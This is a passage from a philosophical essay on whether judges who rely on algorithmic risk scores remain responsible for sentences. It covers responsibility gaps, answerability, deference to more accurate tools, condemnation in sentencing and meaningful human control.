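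Daniel Tigard, whose view Oimann and Tollon also describe, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible and include much besides blame. If Hollis does not deserve blame for the year, Webb can still ask her to justify it. This suits Hollis's case well, since she made a choice and can defend it. It will not satisfy someone who thinks Webb is owed a culprit, because asking for reasons cannot replace blame when blame is required. Flexible practices can also change for the worse, for example if people start to blame whoever is easiest to accuse.

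Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether responsibility gaps exist. They think the debate has made little progress because its participants begin from different theories of responsibility. Philosophers used to assume that a person must be responsible, usually by having capacities such as free will, before it could be right to hold her responsible. In 1962, P. F. Strawson argued that being responsible instead depends on the practice of holding one another responsible. This practice consists of what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Oimann and Tollon place Sparrow, Danaher and Himmelreich with the older view and Tigard with Strawson's. They found nobody who accepts Strawson's view and also believes in responsibility gaps.

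This explains why the two sides often talk past each other, but it may matter less for judges than it appears. If most people began to blame small children, the children would not become responsible. Strawson's followers usually avoid this result by requiring the attitude to be fitting. To decide whether resentment of Hollis is fitting, Webb would have to ask what she knew and what she could have done, the same questions that matter under the older theory. The two theories differ on why those questions matter, but will often lead to the same verdict on her. Oimann and Tollon complain that the debate has mostly been about weapons and self-driving cars described in general terms, and call for attention to concrete cases.

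### The problem of many hands

Matthias and Sparrow trace the responsibility gap to the machine's independence. An older explanation, which applies even without a machine, is that when many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to say who is responsible for what. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The software had errors, the testing was inadequate, and staff failed to follow up accident reports properly. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had learned to ignore them. The researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person.

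Philosophers disagree about whether this is a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat it as an early form of the culpability gap, which companies and bureaucracies can produce without any AI. Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish it from a responsibility gap. Their example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship's design was poor. They argue that several people were responsible for the disaster and we just don't know how much each was responsible for, whereas in a true gap there would be no such fact to discover.

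Which description is right depends on how well the people involved behaved. Suppose a clerk enters another man's arrest in Webb's record, a probation officer copies it into the report, Webb's lawyer skims the file, and Hollis doesn't ask about the arrest. Any of them could have prevented the extra year, and each is somewhat at fault, so there is no gap in responsibility even if nobody can say how to divide the blame. If each had taken reasonable care and the mistake had still got through, nobody would be to blame.

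With the tools that courts use now, responsibility is usually hard to assign because many people are involved (the problem of "many hands"), rather than because the machine is independent. These tools don't act, and few of them learn, but many people contribute to the process that leads from the police record to the sentence. The same problem could arise with a score that a clerk worked out on paper. This suggests a less drastic remedy than giving up the technology. A record of who entered each fact, chose each threshold and checked the results would help to identify who was at fault, if anyone was.

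Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem that Sparrow raised. Courts would find this solution harder to copy. An officer has authority over the soldiers who prepare and launch a weapon, but Hollis can't give orders to the company that built the tool or to the police clerk who typed in the arrest. A court would have to create those links through contracts and rules before it could use them to assign responsibility.

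### Could there be too much responsibility?

Kiener thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because so many people are involved. He begins with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to call this bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he tell them what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best.

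Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable in this way if she caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. The idea resembles strict liability in law, but it requires an answer rather than punishment or compensation. Shoemaker, by contrast, ties answerability to a person's judgment and says that the lorry driver is not answerable.

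Kiener's argument for it draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach but didn't should take them the next day or at least apologise. Likewise, the driver was obliged to avoid hitting anyone. Now that he has hit a child, the next best thing he can do includes answering to the child's parents, because refusing would disrespect them and add to the harm.

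Kiener offers this as the best explanation of the case rather than a proof. Another possible explanation is that the accident gives the driver a new duty of kindness to the people he has hurt, without making him responsible for the death. That duty would also explain why he shouldn't walk off.

When AI causes harm, many people seem to satisfy Kiener's two conditions. Engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have contributed to a self-driving car's crash, and all had some duty to prevent crashes. In his view, each of them is answerable for the crash, and no one becomes less responsible because more people were involved. However, someone who contributed little may have a weaker obligation to respond.

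In Webb's case, strict answerability changes little for Hollis, who is answerable even on accounts like Shoemaker's and Smith's. It makes more difference to the others involved, since even a developer who did careful work would be answerable to Webb for the year.

When many people could answer for a decision, it is impractical to question them all, but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. This problem is less severe in court than after a car crash, because giving reasons is part of the judge's job, which makes it reasonable to question her first. But it would be arbitrary to question only her, since the company and the officials who bought the tool may know much more about what went wrong.

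Kiener expects some readers to object that a lack of blame would still leave a gap. He replies that if everyone gave proper answers, it is unclear why blame would be needed, except where the answers revealed a fault. But the answers he has in mind can be very short, and he says that answerability does not require a detailed explanation. Everyone who contributed to Webb's score could truthfully tell him that they had been careful and were sorry, and he still might not learn why he scored an 8. Although many people would owe him an answer, the moral accountability gap would remain because none of them could explain the score.

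### Taking responsibility without fault

Perhaps someone could close a responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. The philosopher David Enoch argues that the lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but can and should take responsibility. In an earlier paper on autonomous weapons, Kiener argued that people in a suitable position can make themselves responsible for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they are. Goetze's comparison with parents also allows for taking responsibility without being to blame.

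Kiener admits that his earlier view faces the strong objection that saying "I am responsible" can't create responsibility where there was none. He later claims less for the declaration. On his later account, many people are already answerable, and when one of them says she is responsible, the others can direct their questions at her without singling her out unfairly.

If Hollis learned that a hidden flaw had raised Webb's score, she could tell him that she had relied on it, apologise and support any legal route that might shorten his sentence. This would matter a good deal to him, but it would not make her blameworthy, because nothing she says afterwards can change how careful she was. It also depends on her willingness, and a judge may fear that an apology will bring complaints or appeals. A court could avoid relying on volunteers by deciding in advance whose job it is to explain and correct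 errors in the scores. That person would deserve blame for neglecting this duty.

### Which gaps remain when a judge decides?

When a system only advises, the culpability gap is the least common of the gaps described so far. A wrong arrest in the file usually means somebody was careless. If Webb was one of the forty-five, the people who produced the score may have made no mistake, and any fault would then lie in how Hollis used it. Only a flaw that careful people could not have found would leave no one to blame for a harmful mistake. Courts faced such cases long before risk scores, for example when an honest witness identified the wrong man. A tool would make the problem worse mainly by repeating the same flaw in thousands of sentences.

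The moral accountability gap remains after the judge signs the sentence, because signing it does not help her understand the score. The size of the gap depends on the tool. With a published points system, Hollis could show Webb which facts raised his score and by how much, although she might not know why his age counted for more than his job. With a secret formula, she could not show him even that. The gap therefore results largely from which tools courts agree to buy, and they could narrow it by refusing tools whose scores no one is allowed to examine.

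Having a judge sign off on the decision can widen the public accountability gap, because it lets officials blame the judge, as Green warned. The judge can explain one sentence but not the policy behind thousands, since she neither chose the tool nor set its cut-offs. The written justification Green proposes would help, because the agency would have to defend its own choice in public.

The active responsibility gap may be the most persistent, because advice gives everyone a reason to rely on someone else. The developers can assume that a judge will catch the errors, while Hollis assumes that the developers have tested the tool. Both assumptions are somewhat reasonable, and they become more so as the tool improves. But a flaw could go unnoticed for years while each trusts the other to look for it.

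## If a judge follows a more accurate algorithm, is the sentence still the judge's own?

Suppose Judge Hollis has good evidence that the tool predicts reoffending better than she does. She reads Webb's file, feels sure he has learned his lesson, and then sees the score of 8. The argument for trusting the score is that her feeling is only weak evidence against it. In the earlier example, the tool was right about seventy of a hundred defendants, including twenty of the thirty on whom it and Hollis disagreed. Her disagreement therefore lowers the chance that the tool is right only slightly, from 70 per cent to about 67. If she followed her own view in half of those thirty cases, picked at random, she could expect to get fifteen right instead of twenty.

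This tells her what to believe about Webb. It doesn't settle whether the sentence is still her own when she acts on that belief.

### Should the score replace her reasons or join them?

Philosophers who study expertise disagree about how to treat a better-informed source, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies their two main answers to AI. On the first view, preemptionism, the source's verdict replaces your own reasons. Joseph Raz developed the idea for authorities that tell people what to do, such as the law, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. For example, a patient who has looked up her symptoms online drops her own guess when she hears the doctor's diagnosis, rather than averaging the two. Preemptionists argue from track records that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own reasons will tend to make you wrong more often. Hollis loses five correct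 predictions this way when she follows her own judgment in half of her disagreements with the algorithm.

On the second view, the total evidence view, a person adds the verdict to the reasons she already has and gives it heavy weight. Lange prefers this view for AI. One danger of letting the verdict replace those reasons is that users may assume the output of a system with a good record already reflects everything they know. Hollis might assume that the tool's output reflects a letter from Webb's employer when nobody entered the letter. Another is that she would give up her own grounds for a belief and get no others in return, because an opaque system supplies only its output, whereas a doctor can usually explain a diagnosis.

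Lange's own rule is to defer to a system of proven reliability unless one of four things is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable. Hollis's tool might have a good record with men in cities but none with women or in rural counties.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as a study showing that the tool overrates young burglars.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
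- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the knowledge that an arrest on Webb's record belongs to another man.

When none of these applies, the user defers. Hollis's feeling about Webb would then count for no more than it does on Zagzebski's view, so the two views are closer in practice than they first appear. The main difference is that Lange's rule requires Hollis, before she defers, to know what the tool covers and how it tends to fail, and then to look for facts it has missed. If she does this and finds nothing, she is still relying on a score that isn't her own, but the conclusion that it is good enough to use for Webb is hers.

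Scholars disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority at all. Lange follows Rico Hauswald in thinking that some systems might qualify, if authority depends on being reliable and better placed to know rather than on having beliefs. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Termine and Facchini deny that high accuracy makes a system an expert or obliges people to rely on its predictions. But the track-record argument doesn't require the system to be an expert. A nurse should believe a thermometer over her hand on the patient's forehead, even though the thermometer has no expertise. A stronger objection is that courts seldom have a tool with the necessary record. Lange thinks that few current AI systems would qualify, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when they fail. COMPAS did not meet that standard in Wisconsin in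 2016, when nobody had completed a study validating it for the state.

### Doctors who disagree with a machine

Philosophers of medicine have discussed the same problem in more detail. In *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a possible skin cancer differently, with similar confidence. They say the dermatologist could reasonably defer, because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. They also warn that any gain in accuracy comes with opacity, which makes it harder to tell how reliable a given diagnosis is and may undermine the doctor's authority. Their reason for deferring does not apply to Hollis, because developers fit risk tools to records of rearrest rather than to the opinions of good judges, so she can rely only on the tool's track record.

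Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, compare the algorithm with a colleague who gives a second opinion. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more tests. A doctor who disagrees with an algorithm can't exchange reasons with it or find out what its diagnosis is based on, so the burden of proof falls on her if she rejects it.

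Kempt and Nagel imagine a doctor who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague gives a different diagnosis and dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say we would not allow the doctor to adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. This seems wrong, because the colleague's death doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be correct. A doctor who ignored it because the colleague had died would be putting the sharing of blame ahead of the patient. She may still adopt the diagnosis, but because she can no longer ask for the reasons behind it, she will have to take responsibility for it without being able to explain it fully.

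They propose a "rule of disagreement". If the machine's diagnosis matches the doctor's, no further step is needed. If it differs, another doctor must give an opinion. A court could copy this by sending a case to a second judge whenever the first wanted to depart from a score. But if the aim is accuracy, the second judge may not help much. Suppose that each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, that the tool is right 70 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are all independent. In 1,000 cases, both judges would wrongly disagree with the tool in 112 and rightly disagree with it in 108. So when both judges disagree with the tool, it is about as likely to be right as they are. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, the tool is more likely to be right.

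Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object that a second opinion takes time a patient may not have and can add another disagreement. The delay matters less in court, where a judge can usually adjourn a sentencing. They also question whether either the doctor or the AI must prevail. In their invented case, a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung has a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor, who has heard the patient's worries about bleeding, prefers to monitor him without treatment. The recommendation might lead her to choose a short course of blood thinners instead. Hollis also has options between ignoring the score and adding a year, such as three years followed by closer supervision.

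Pozzi and colleagues add that accuracy is a good measure of a diagnosis but a poorer measure of a recommended treatment, which also depends on what risks are worth taking. Likewise, accuracy is a better measure of a prediction that Webb will reoffend than of a recommendation that he serve four years, so the argument for deferring to the algorithm is much stronger for the prediction.

### Followed or overrode, right or wrong

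We can vary Webb's case in two ways. Hollis either follows the score and sentences Webb to four years, or overrides it and sentences him to three. And Webb either would or would not have committed another burglary in the year after a three-year term.

If the judge follows the risk score and the defendant would have reoffended, the extra year in prison prevents a burglary. She deserves little credit for knowing that he was dangerous, because she learned that from the tool. She may deserve some for checking that the score was fit to use and, if the risk did justify the extra year, for deciding that it did.

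If the judge follows the algorithm and the defendant would not have reoffended, as in the original case, he loses a year for nothing. Kempt and Nagel discuss the argument that people are less to blame for following an accurate system into a mistake, because its accuracy gave them a reason to trust it over their own judgment. They reply that a doctor must still make a diagnosis herself, since otherwise nobody could be responsible for an error. That is a reason to want her to make the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that she is fully to blame if she carefully relied on a good system. The argument for reduced blame seems right if she couldn't have detected the mistake. It would not reduce the judge's blame if the mistaken arrest was on the first page of the file and she didn't read it.

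Suppose the judge overrides the score and Webb stays out of trouble. She deserves full credit if she did so because she had spotted the clerk's error, which the tool could not have done. If she had only a feeling about him, she was lucky, since overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

The judge's decision is hardest to defend if she overrides the algorithm and Webb commits another burglary. The victim will ask why the judge set aside a prediction she knew to be more reliable than her own, and a feeling about Webb is a poor answer. But she might have accepted that Webb was likely to reoffend and still given him three years because she thought his crime deserved no more. She would then have exposed other people to a risk to avoid punishing Webb more than he deserved. Since she would have made no error of prediction, she can be blamed only if that choice was wrong.

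Unless we accept moral luck, whether Hollis deserves blame or credit in each case depends on how she reached her decision, not on what Webb would have done. As the tool becomes more accurate, she needs less justification for following it and more for overriding it. A judge who wanted above all to avoid blame for her predictions would eventually follow the tool every time.

### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

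In *Justice by Algorithm*, Taylor (2023) asks what would be lost if a judge followed an algorithm for the whole sentence. He imagines two judges. Judge Judy weighs the relevant factors herself and chooses a sentence. Judge Joe consults a program called ProTRACTOR and always imposes the sentence it recommends, without exercising any judgment of his own. Taylor stipulates that ProTRACTOR is as good as Judy at identifying the appropriate sentence, so that any objection to Joe must concern how he decides. He accepts that few real judges behave like Joe, and that a program this good may be a long way off, since it would have to account for motive, harm and premeditation as well as risk.

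Taylor argues that Joe's sentences no longer condemn anyone. He starts from Joel Feinberg's 1965 account of punishment as a way of expressing resentment and disapproval. A prison term for murder carries a stigma that a parking fine does not, and that stigma is part of what makes it a punishment. According to Feinberg, a state that left serious crimes unpunished would seem to accept them. Taylor adds that condemnation can support victims' self-respect by showing them that their community takes their rights seriously. Condemnation can also come in degrees, as when a judge gives a sentence near the maximum and mentions the offender's lack of remorse to show that this crime was worse than others of its kind.

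Many philosophers doubt that the need to condemn offenders can justify locking them up, since a public statement would condemn them with much less harm. Taylor thinks his argument survives this objection. If something else justifies punishment, such as preventing crime, courts will have to pass sentences anyway, and it is still valuable for them to express condemnation.

A sentence can condemn only if someone is in a position to do the condemning and the public can observe it. Taylor thinks nobody in Joe's courtroom is in that position. Joe could reject any of ProTRACTOR's recommendations, but he has decided in advance not to consider whether he should, so he has no control over the content of each sentence. He is answerable for his policy of deferring to ProTRACTOR, but in Taylor's view it would make no sense to ask him to answer for each sentence that results.

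Taylor argues that Joe lacks attributability, though he could still be accountable, since we might well blame him for each unjust sentence if he knowingly relied on a bad program. Suppose ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have discovered in advance. Its harsher sentences for Black defendants would not express Joe's values if he had no such bias. Similarly, when he gives one burglar four years and another three, the difference does not express a belief on his part that the first burglary was worse.

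The claim about attributability is convincing, but Taylor goes too far in saying that Joe need not answer for particular sentences. Giving reasons to the person he is sending to prison is part of a judge's job, and Joe can't give up that duty by adopting a policy. People who hand over work also usually remain responsible for the result. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who use AI enhancements to do part of their thinking remain just as responsible for mistakes in what they report. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, finds that most of the authors it covers likewise hold doctors responsible for the consequences when they delegate tasks to AI. Webb can reasonably ask Joe why he got four years, but Joe can only answer that ProTRACTOR is reliable and recommended four. That is a reason to believe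 that four years is the right sentence, but it does not tell Webb what makes it right.

### From judicial control to public control

Taylor considers three conditions, looking for the weakest one under which a sentence informed by an algorithm would still express condemnation. He does not conclude that courts must avoid algorithms.

Under meaningful judicial control, judges would treat a recommendation as one consideration, understand why the program made it, and impose it only if they agreed. Taylor thinks this would be enough but doubts that courts could achieve it. A program as good as Judy might be too complex for judges to understand, companies may keep its workings secret, and automation bias may stop judges from using their discretion.

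Someone other than the judge can have meaningful human control over a sentence. Taylor took this idea from debates about autonomous weapons, because programmers and regulators can also exercise control over a weapon, long before a commander uses it. Likewise, if developers write a program so that it predictably gives longer sentences for burglaries of occupied homes, they may be condemning those burglaries more strongly, even if the judge adds nothing.

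However, it matters who condemns the crime. A burglary victim needs to know that her community disapproves of what was done, and only someone with standing to act on the community's behalf can tell her so. Learning that a software engineer disapproves does little for her. Taylor therefore settles on meaningful public control, which requires that "public agents" have meaningful control over sentencing decisions. Public agents include judges, but also officials in a public agency that designs a sentencing program.

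Joe's sentences could still condemn offenders if public officials had designed ProTRACTOR and understood what it would recommend and why. Machine learning makes this harder, since no programmer writes the rules that determine each sentence. A private company could also build the program, but only under specifications strict enough that its staff carried out the community's values rather than their own. Otherwise, Taylor says, the government may have to build it. COMPAS would have trouble meeting these conditions, since its developer refused to disclose how it weighs factors.

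Taylor also considers an objection drawn from Tommie Shelby, who argues that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes may lack the standing to condemn them. Such a state might lose nothing by leaving sentencing to a private company. Taylor replies that when public officials make the decisions, the state's hypocrisy is easier to see.

### Ryberg's reply

Jesper Ryberg replied to Taylor in 2024. He questions both the premise that sentencing should condemn and the claim that Joe's sentences do not.

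Ryberg first considers how the premise looks to people who judge a practice by its consequences. They would want evidence that condemnation at sentencing benefits victims, and Taylor offers none. They would also want to know whether it adds anything, since the conviction and the punishment may already condemn the offender. Even if it does, more consistent, faster or cheaper sentencing might be worth more. Retributivists, who think offenders deserve punishment, have a different reason for doubt. If an offender deserves the condemnation that two years in prison conveys, he gets it when the court imposes two years, however it reached that figure.

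Ryberg is right that Taylor has not shown how much condemnation at sentencing is worth, so a court can't use the argument to decide how much accuracy to give up for it. But a conviction is a poor substitute for that condemnation, because it establishes that Webb committed burglary, not how bad his burglary was compared with others. The length of the sentence can convey that, but only if it depends on how bad someone thought the crime was. If a clerk had chosen the two years at random and they happened to be what Webb deserved, it is doubtful that anyone would have told him how wrong his crime was.

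Suppose Judy and Joe each tell an offender that what he did was wrong and that he will serve a year in prison for it. The offender and the public hear the same words from both judges. Ryberg examines several explanations of why only Judy's words would condemn the offender.

One possible difference is that part of Joe's process is hidden inside a program. But much of Judy's is hidden too, because judges don't state every consideration and may not know exactly how they reached a figure. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand complete openness. A demand for reasons is harder to dismiss, since Judy can at least be asked for hers and say something about Webb's crime.

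Perhaps condemnation requires a negative attitude that Joe lacks. Ryberg answers that judges who deal with petty thefts all day may feel nothing, or feel pity, and still condemn the thieves. Joe also knows what the offender did and may be as disgusted by it as Judy is. Both points are good if the attitude is an emotion, but Taylor could mean a judgment that this crime was bad enough to deserve this sentence. Joe has made no such judgment about Webb's four-year sentence, even if he detests burglary.

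Ryberg next uses examples to argue that a judge can condemn without relying on her own reasoning or values. In some places, the law sets a fixed fine for minor shoplifting. A judge who tells a shoplifter that he did wrong and must pay 100 dollars seems to condemn him, although she had no choice about the amount. Judges who oppose "three strikes" laws, which impose severe terms on repeat offenders, still condemn the people they sentence under them. These examples show that condemnation doesn't require judicial control, but Taylor himself gave up that requirement, and they fit a requirement of public control well. Legislators chose the fine and can say why shoplifting deserves it, so the judge speaks for a community that has decided what the offense deserves. If a machine-learning program produced Webb's four-year sentence in a way that no official understands, nobody has decided what he deserves.

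Finally, Ryberg doubts that Joe loses his standing to speak for the public. Joe is still the appointed judge, and his sentences match the public's values as well as Judy's do. Ryberg compares him with a president who apologises to a minority group for the state's past mistreatment of them. The president promises compensation and leaves the complicated calculation to an algorithm, perhaps one developed by a private firm. It is hard to believe that using the algorithm would undo the apology.

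This is Ryberg's best argument, and it shows that Taylor is wrong to say that Joe's sentencing is not condemnatory at all. Joe can tell Webb, on the community's behalf, that burglary is wrong. But in the president's case, the apology is separate from the amount. If the algorithm awarded one family twice as much as another and no official could say why, both families would still have received an apology. The family that received less could not treat the difference as the state's judgment that they had suffered less, because nobody in the state had made that judgment. In sentencing, the amount is a large part of the message, and Joe can't tell Webb why his burglary deserves four years when another man's deserves three.

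Neither side's argument applies directly to the risk scores that courts use now. Hollis thought Webb's crime deserved about three years and added a fourth because Webb might offend again. The fourth year expresses a fear about the future, so it would not be condemnation even if Judy had added it after long thought. But Webb's victim may hear that he got four years and conclude that the court took the burglary more seriously than it did. Hollis could avoid this by saying in court how much of the sentence was for the crime and how much was for the risk.

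### Does responsibility trace back to the choice to rely on the tool?

Even if Joe isn't fully responsible for a sentence when he passes it, he might be responsible because he chose earlier to rely on ProTRACTOR, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. Whether Joe is responsible in this way depends on what he knew, or should have found out, when he made that choice.

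The philosopher Holly Smith discussed such cases in 1983 as "culpable ignorance". In her best-known example, a doctor harms a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know of the danger because he hasn't kept up with the medical journals. He acts in good faith, so any blame for the injury must come from his earlier failure to read them.

If Joe had adopted ProTRACTOR without looking at tests that showed it was unreliable for young men, he would be in the doctor's position. On the everyday view, he would be to blame for Webb's sentence because a careful judge would have looked. Rosen, Zimmerman and Levy hold a stricter view, which excuses Hollis if she never knowingly skipped a check. They would also excuse Joe if he didn't know he was doing wrong when he ignored the tests, for example because he sincerely thought that reading them was someone else's job. Excusing Joe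 is even less attractive than excusing Hollis, since he gave up his judgment in every case rather than overlooking a mistake in one.

Tracing is less useful when the earlier choice was a good one. In the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, Eva Schmidt describes a company whose recruitment system rejects a Black applicant because of a rare bias that both the developers' tests and an independent certifier had missed. As in other culpability gaps, everyone took care, and Schmidt thinks it is difficult to hold the developers or the company even indirectly responsible. Having a recruiter make the final decision would not help by itself, because the recruiter may not know about the bias either.

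This is a serious problem for any attempt to blame a judge who follows a more accurate algorithm. If the algorithm is more accurate and she had good evidence of it, relying on it may have been the best choice available, unlike getting drunk, and we can't trace blame back to a choice that was not blameworthy. The choice may not even have been hers. Kentucky requires sentencing judges to consider risk assessments, so the state made the first decision to use a tool.

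Unlike the driver, who may be too drunk to reconsider by the time of the crash, Joe can reconsider his choice every day. If an appeal court overturned three of his sentences for young burglars in one year, he would have a reason to look again at ProTRACTOR. If he didn't do so, his ignorance would become culpable, however sensible his original choice had been. A judge who relies on a tool therefore has to keep checking it after she adopts it.

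Even when tracing succeeds, it establishes only accountability and does not restore what Taylor thinks is missing. A driver may be blameworthy for injuring a cyclist because he chose to drink, but the injury does not express anything he thought about the cyclist. Likewise, if Joe was careless in choosing ProTRACTOR, we can blame him for Webb's needless year, but we can't treat the four-year sentence as his view of what Webb deserved.

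### Laboratories, psychiatrists and recommended sentences

Courts have long depended on experts whose work judges can't repeat. If a laboratory reports that DNA on a broken window matches Webb's, a judge who convicts him probably doesn't understand the chemistry, but we don't attribute the conviction to the laboratory. If a technician swapped two samples, we would normally blame the technician or the laboratory, not the judge. A judge can therefore rely on someone else for a fact and still own the decision, which supports Hollis's use of the score as long as the score is good enough.

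A court can check a DNA match in ways that it cannot check a risk score. A laboratory can test its methods on samples whose source it knows, and it can retest Webb's sample if his lawyer disputes the result. No retest can show whether he would have reoffended during a year he spent in prison. A match also concerns Webb himself, while his risk score of 8 places him in a group in which almost half do not reoffend.

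A psychiatrist who tells the court that Webb is dangerous is a closer comparison, because she also makes a prediction, which may be no better than the tool's. But Webb's lawyer can cross-examine her. He can ask what she would have said if Webb had had a job, or whether she knew that one of the arrests was not his, and she can change her mind in the witness box. Kempt and Nagel's point about colleagues applies here, since a score can't exchange reasons with anyone. The tool's developer could testify about how the formula works, or run it again without the mistaken arrest. A court that wanted to treat a score like expert evidence would have to make such a witness available.

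The comparison fails when the advice covers the sentence itself. The laboratory and the psychiatrist each answer one question the judge needs to settle, and leave her to decide what should follow. If the psychiatrist added that Webb ought to serve four years, she would be speaking outside her expertise. A recommended sentence depends on value judgments, and knowing more than the judge about reoffending does not give anyone a better claim to make those judgments for the community.

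Judges also receive recommended sentences from people, including prosecutors and, in some courts, probation officers. A judge who always imposed the probation officer's figure would neglect her job much as Joe does. Taylor's condition of public control might still be met, even though the judge had added nothing, because the sentence would come from a public official who had considered the defendant and could be called to explain it. There may be no such official when the recommendation comes from an algorithm.

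A program might supply written reasons with its recommendation, as language models can. If Hollis read them, checked them against the file and agreed, she could adopt the sentence as her own, as a judge can adopt an opinion her clerk drafted. She would not need to know how the program produced the text, because she would be relying on the reasons themselves. But she would have to be willing to reject a sentence if the reasons did not persuade her, even if the program had an excellent record. If she would sign it anyway, the reasons would not be hers, though they might still help Webb understand his sentence.

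## What kind of control would make the human responsible?

A judge who would sign whatever a program recommended still has the power to refuse, but that power may be too little to make her responsible for the sentence. Control strong enough to make humans responsible for what a system does is usually called meaningful human control, as distinct from a formal power of veto.

### The person at the button

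The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 coined it, according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the group examined a British minister's promise that weapons would always operate under human control. The defence ministry's doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based only on its sensors as a small technical step that could be entirely legal. The promise did not clearly rule this out, because someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, and a government could call that control. Article 36 wanted more than such limits. For each individual attack, the people responsible would need adequate information about the target and the likely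 effects, a human would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people responsible would be accountable for the result.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, explained to delegates at a UN meeting that the positive action is not enough by itself. Someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without clearly understanding the situation, does not substantively control the attack. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, also require that designers build and test the weapon for effective control and that operators have proper training. Judge Hollis can't supply the design, testing or training on the morning of Webb's hearing, just as an operator can't supply them at the moment of firing.

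People could agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from guidance control, which requires the person's own decision process to respond to reasons, and treat the machine as part of that process. Their account has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

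### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the result. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which you know that Federer won this year's final only if you would not have believed it had he lost. A viewer who unknowingly watched a recording of last year's final, which Federer won, doesn't know that he won this year's, even if he did, because the viewer would have believed it anyway.

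Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. It relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A risk tool has a similar fault if it predicts arrests well only because it reflects where the police patrol.

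The condition can be applied to Hollis's court in steps:

1. Decide what belongs to the system. It includes the tool, the officer who enters the data, the court's rules and Hollis herself. A tool that ignores remorse does not cause a failure if she takes remorse into account.
2. Decide whose reasons count. The condition itself requires only that they be human reasons. In sentencing, they would include the legislature's reasons for the range of two to five years and the reasons Hollis finds in Webb's own case, but not the vendor's wish to sell more licences.
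3. Change a relevant fact and see whether the sentence changes. Tracking fails if another man's arrest raised Webb's score to 8, the court removes the arrest from his record, and he still gets the extra year.
4. Change an irrelevant fact and see whether the sentence stays the same. Tracking fails if Webb would have served three years had the police patrolled his street less.
5. Change the reasons. If the legislature decided that youth should always shorten a sentence, and the court went on adding time because youth raised the score, tracking would fail.

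Nozick's test would rule out every risk tool if it were applied strictly to Webb's future. Webb scored 8 although he would not have reoffended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow probabilistic tools if someone sets a reasonable threshold for how reliably the tools must respond to the facts. It seems better to say that a good tool can track Webb's risk but not his future. Whether risk is a good enough reason for another year in prison is a moral question, and people who disagree about it will also disagree about whether the court meets the condition.

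A court can also improve tracking without changing the tool. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it has its own lane. A court could likewise use a tool only for decisions that raise few questions it can't handle, such as which low-risk offenders to consider for a sentence outside prison.

### Tracing

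Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

An army could fail this condition without anyone acting in bad faith. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no single person has all the necessary understanding, even though the programmers and commanders have it between them.

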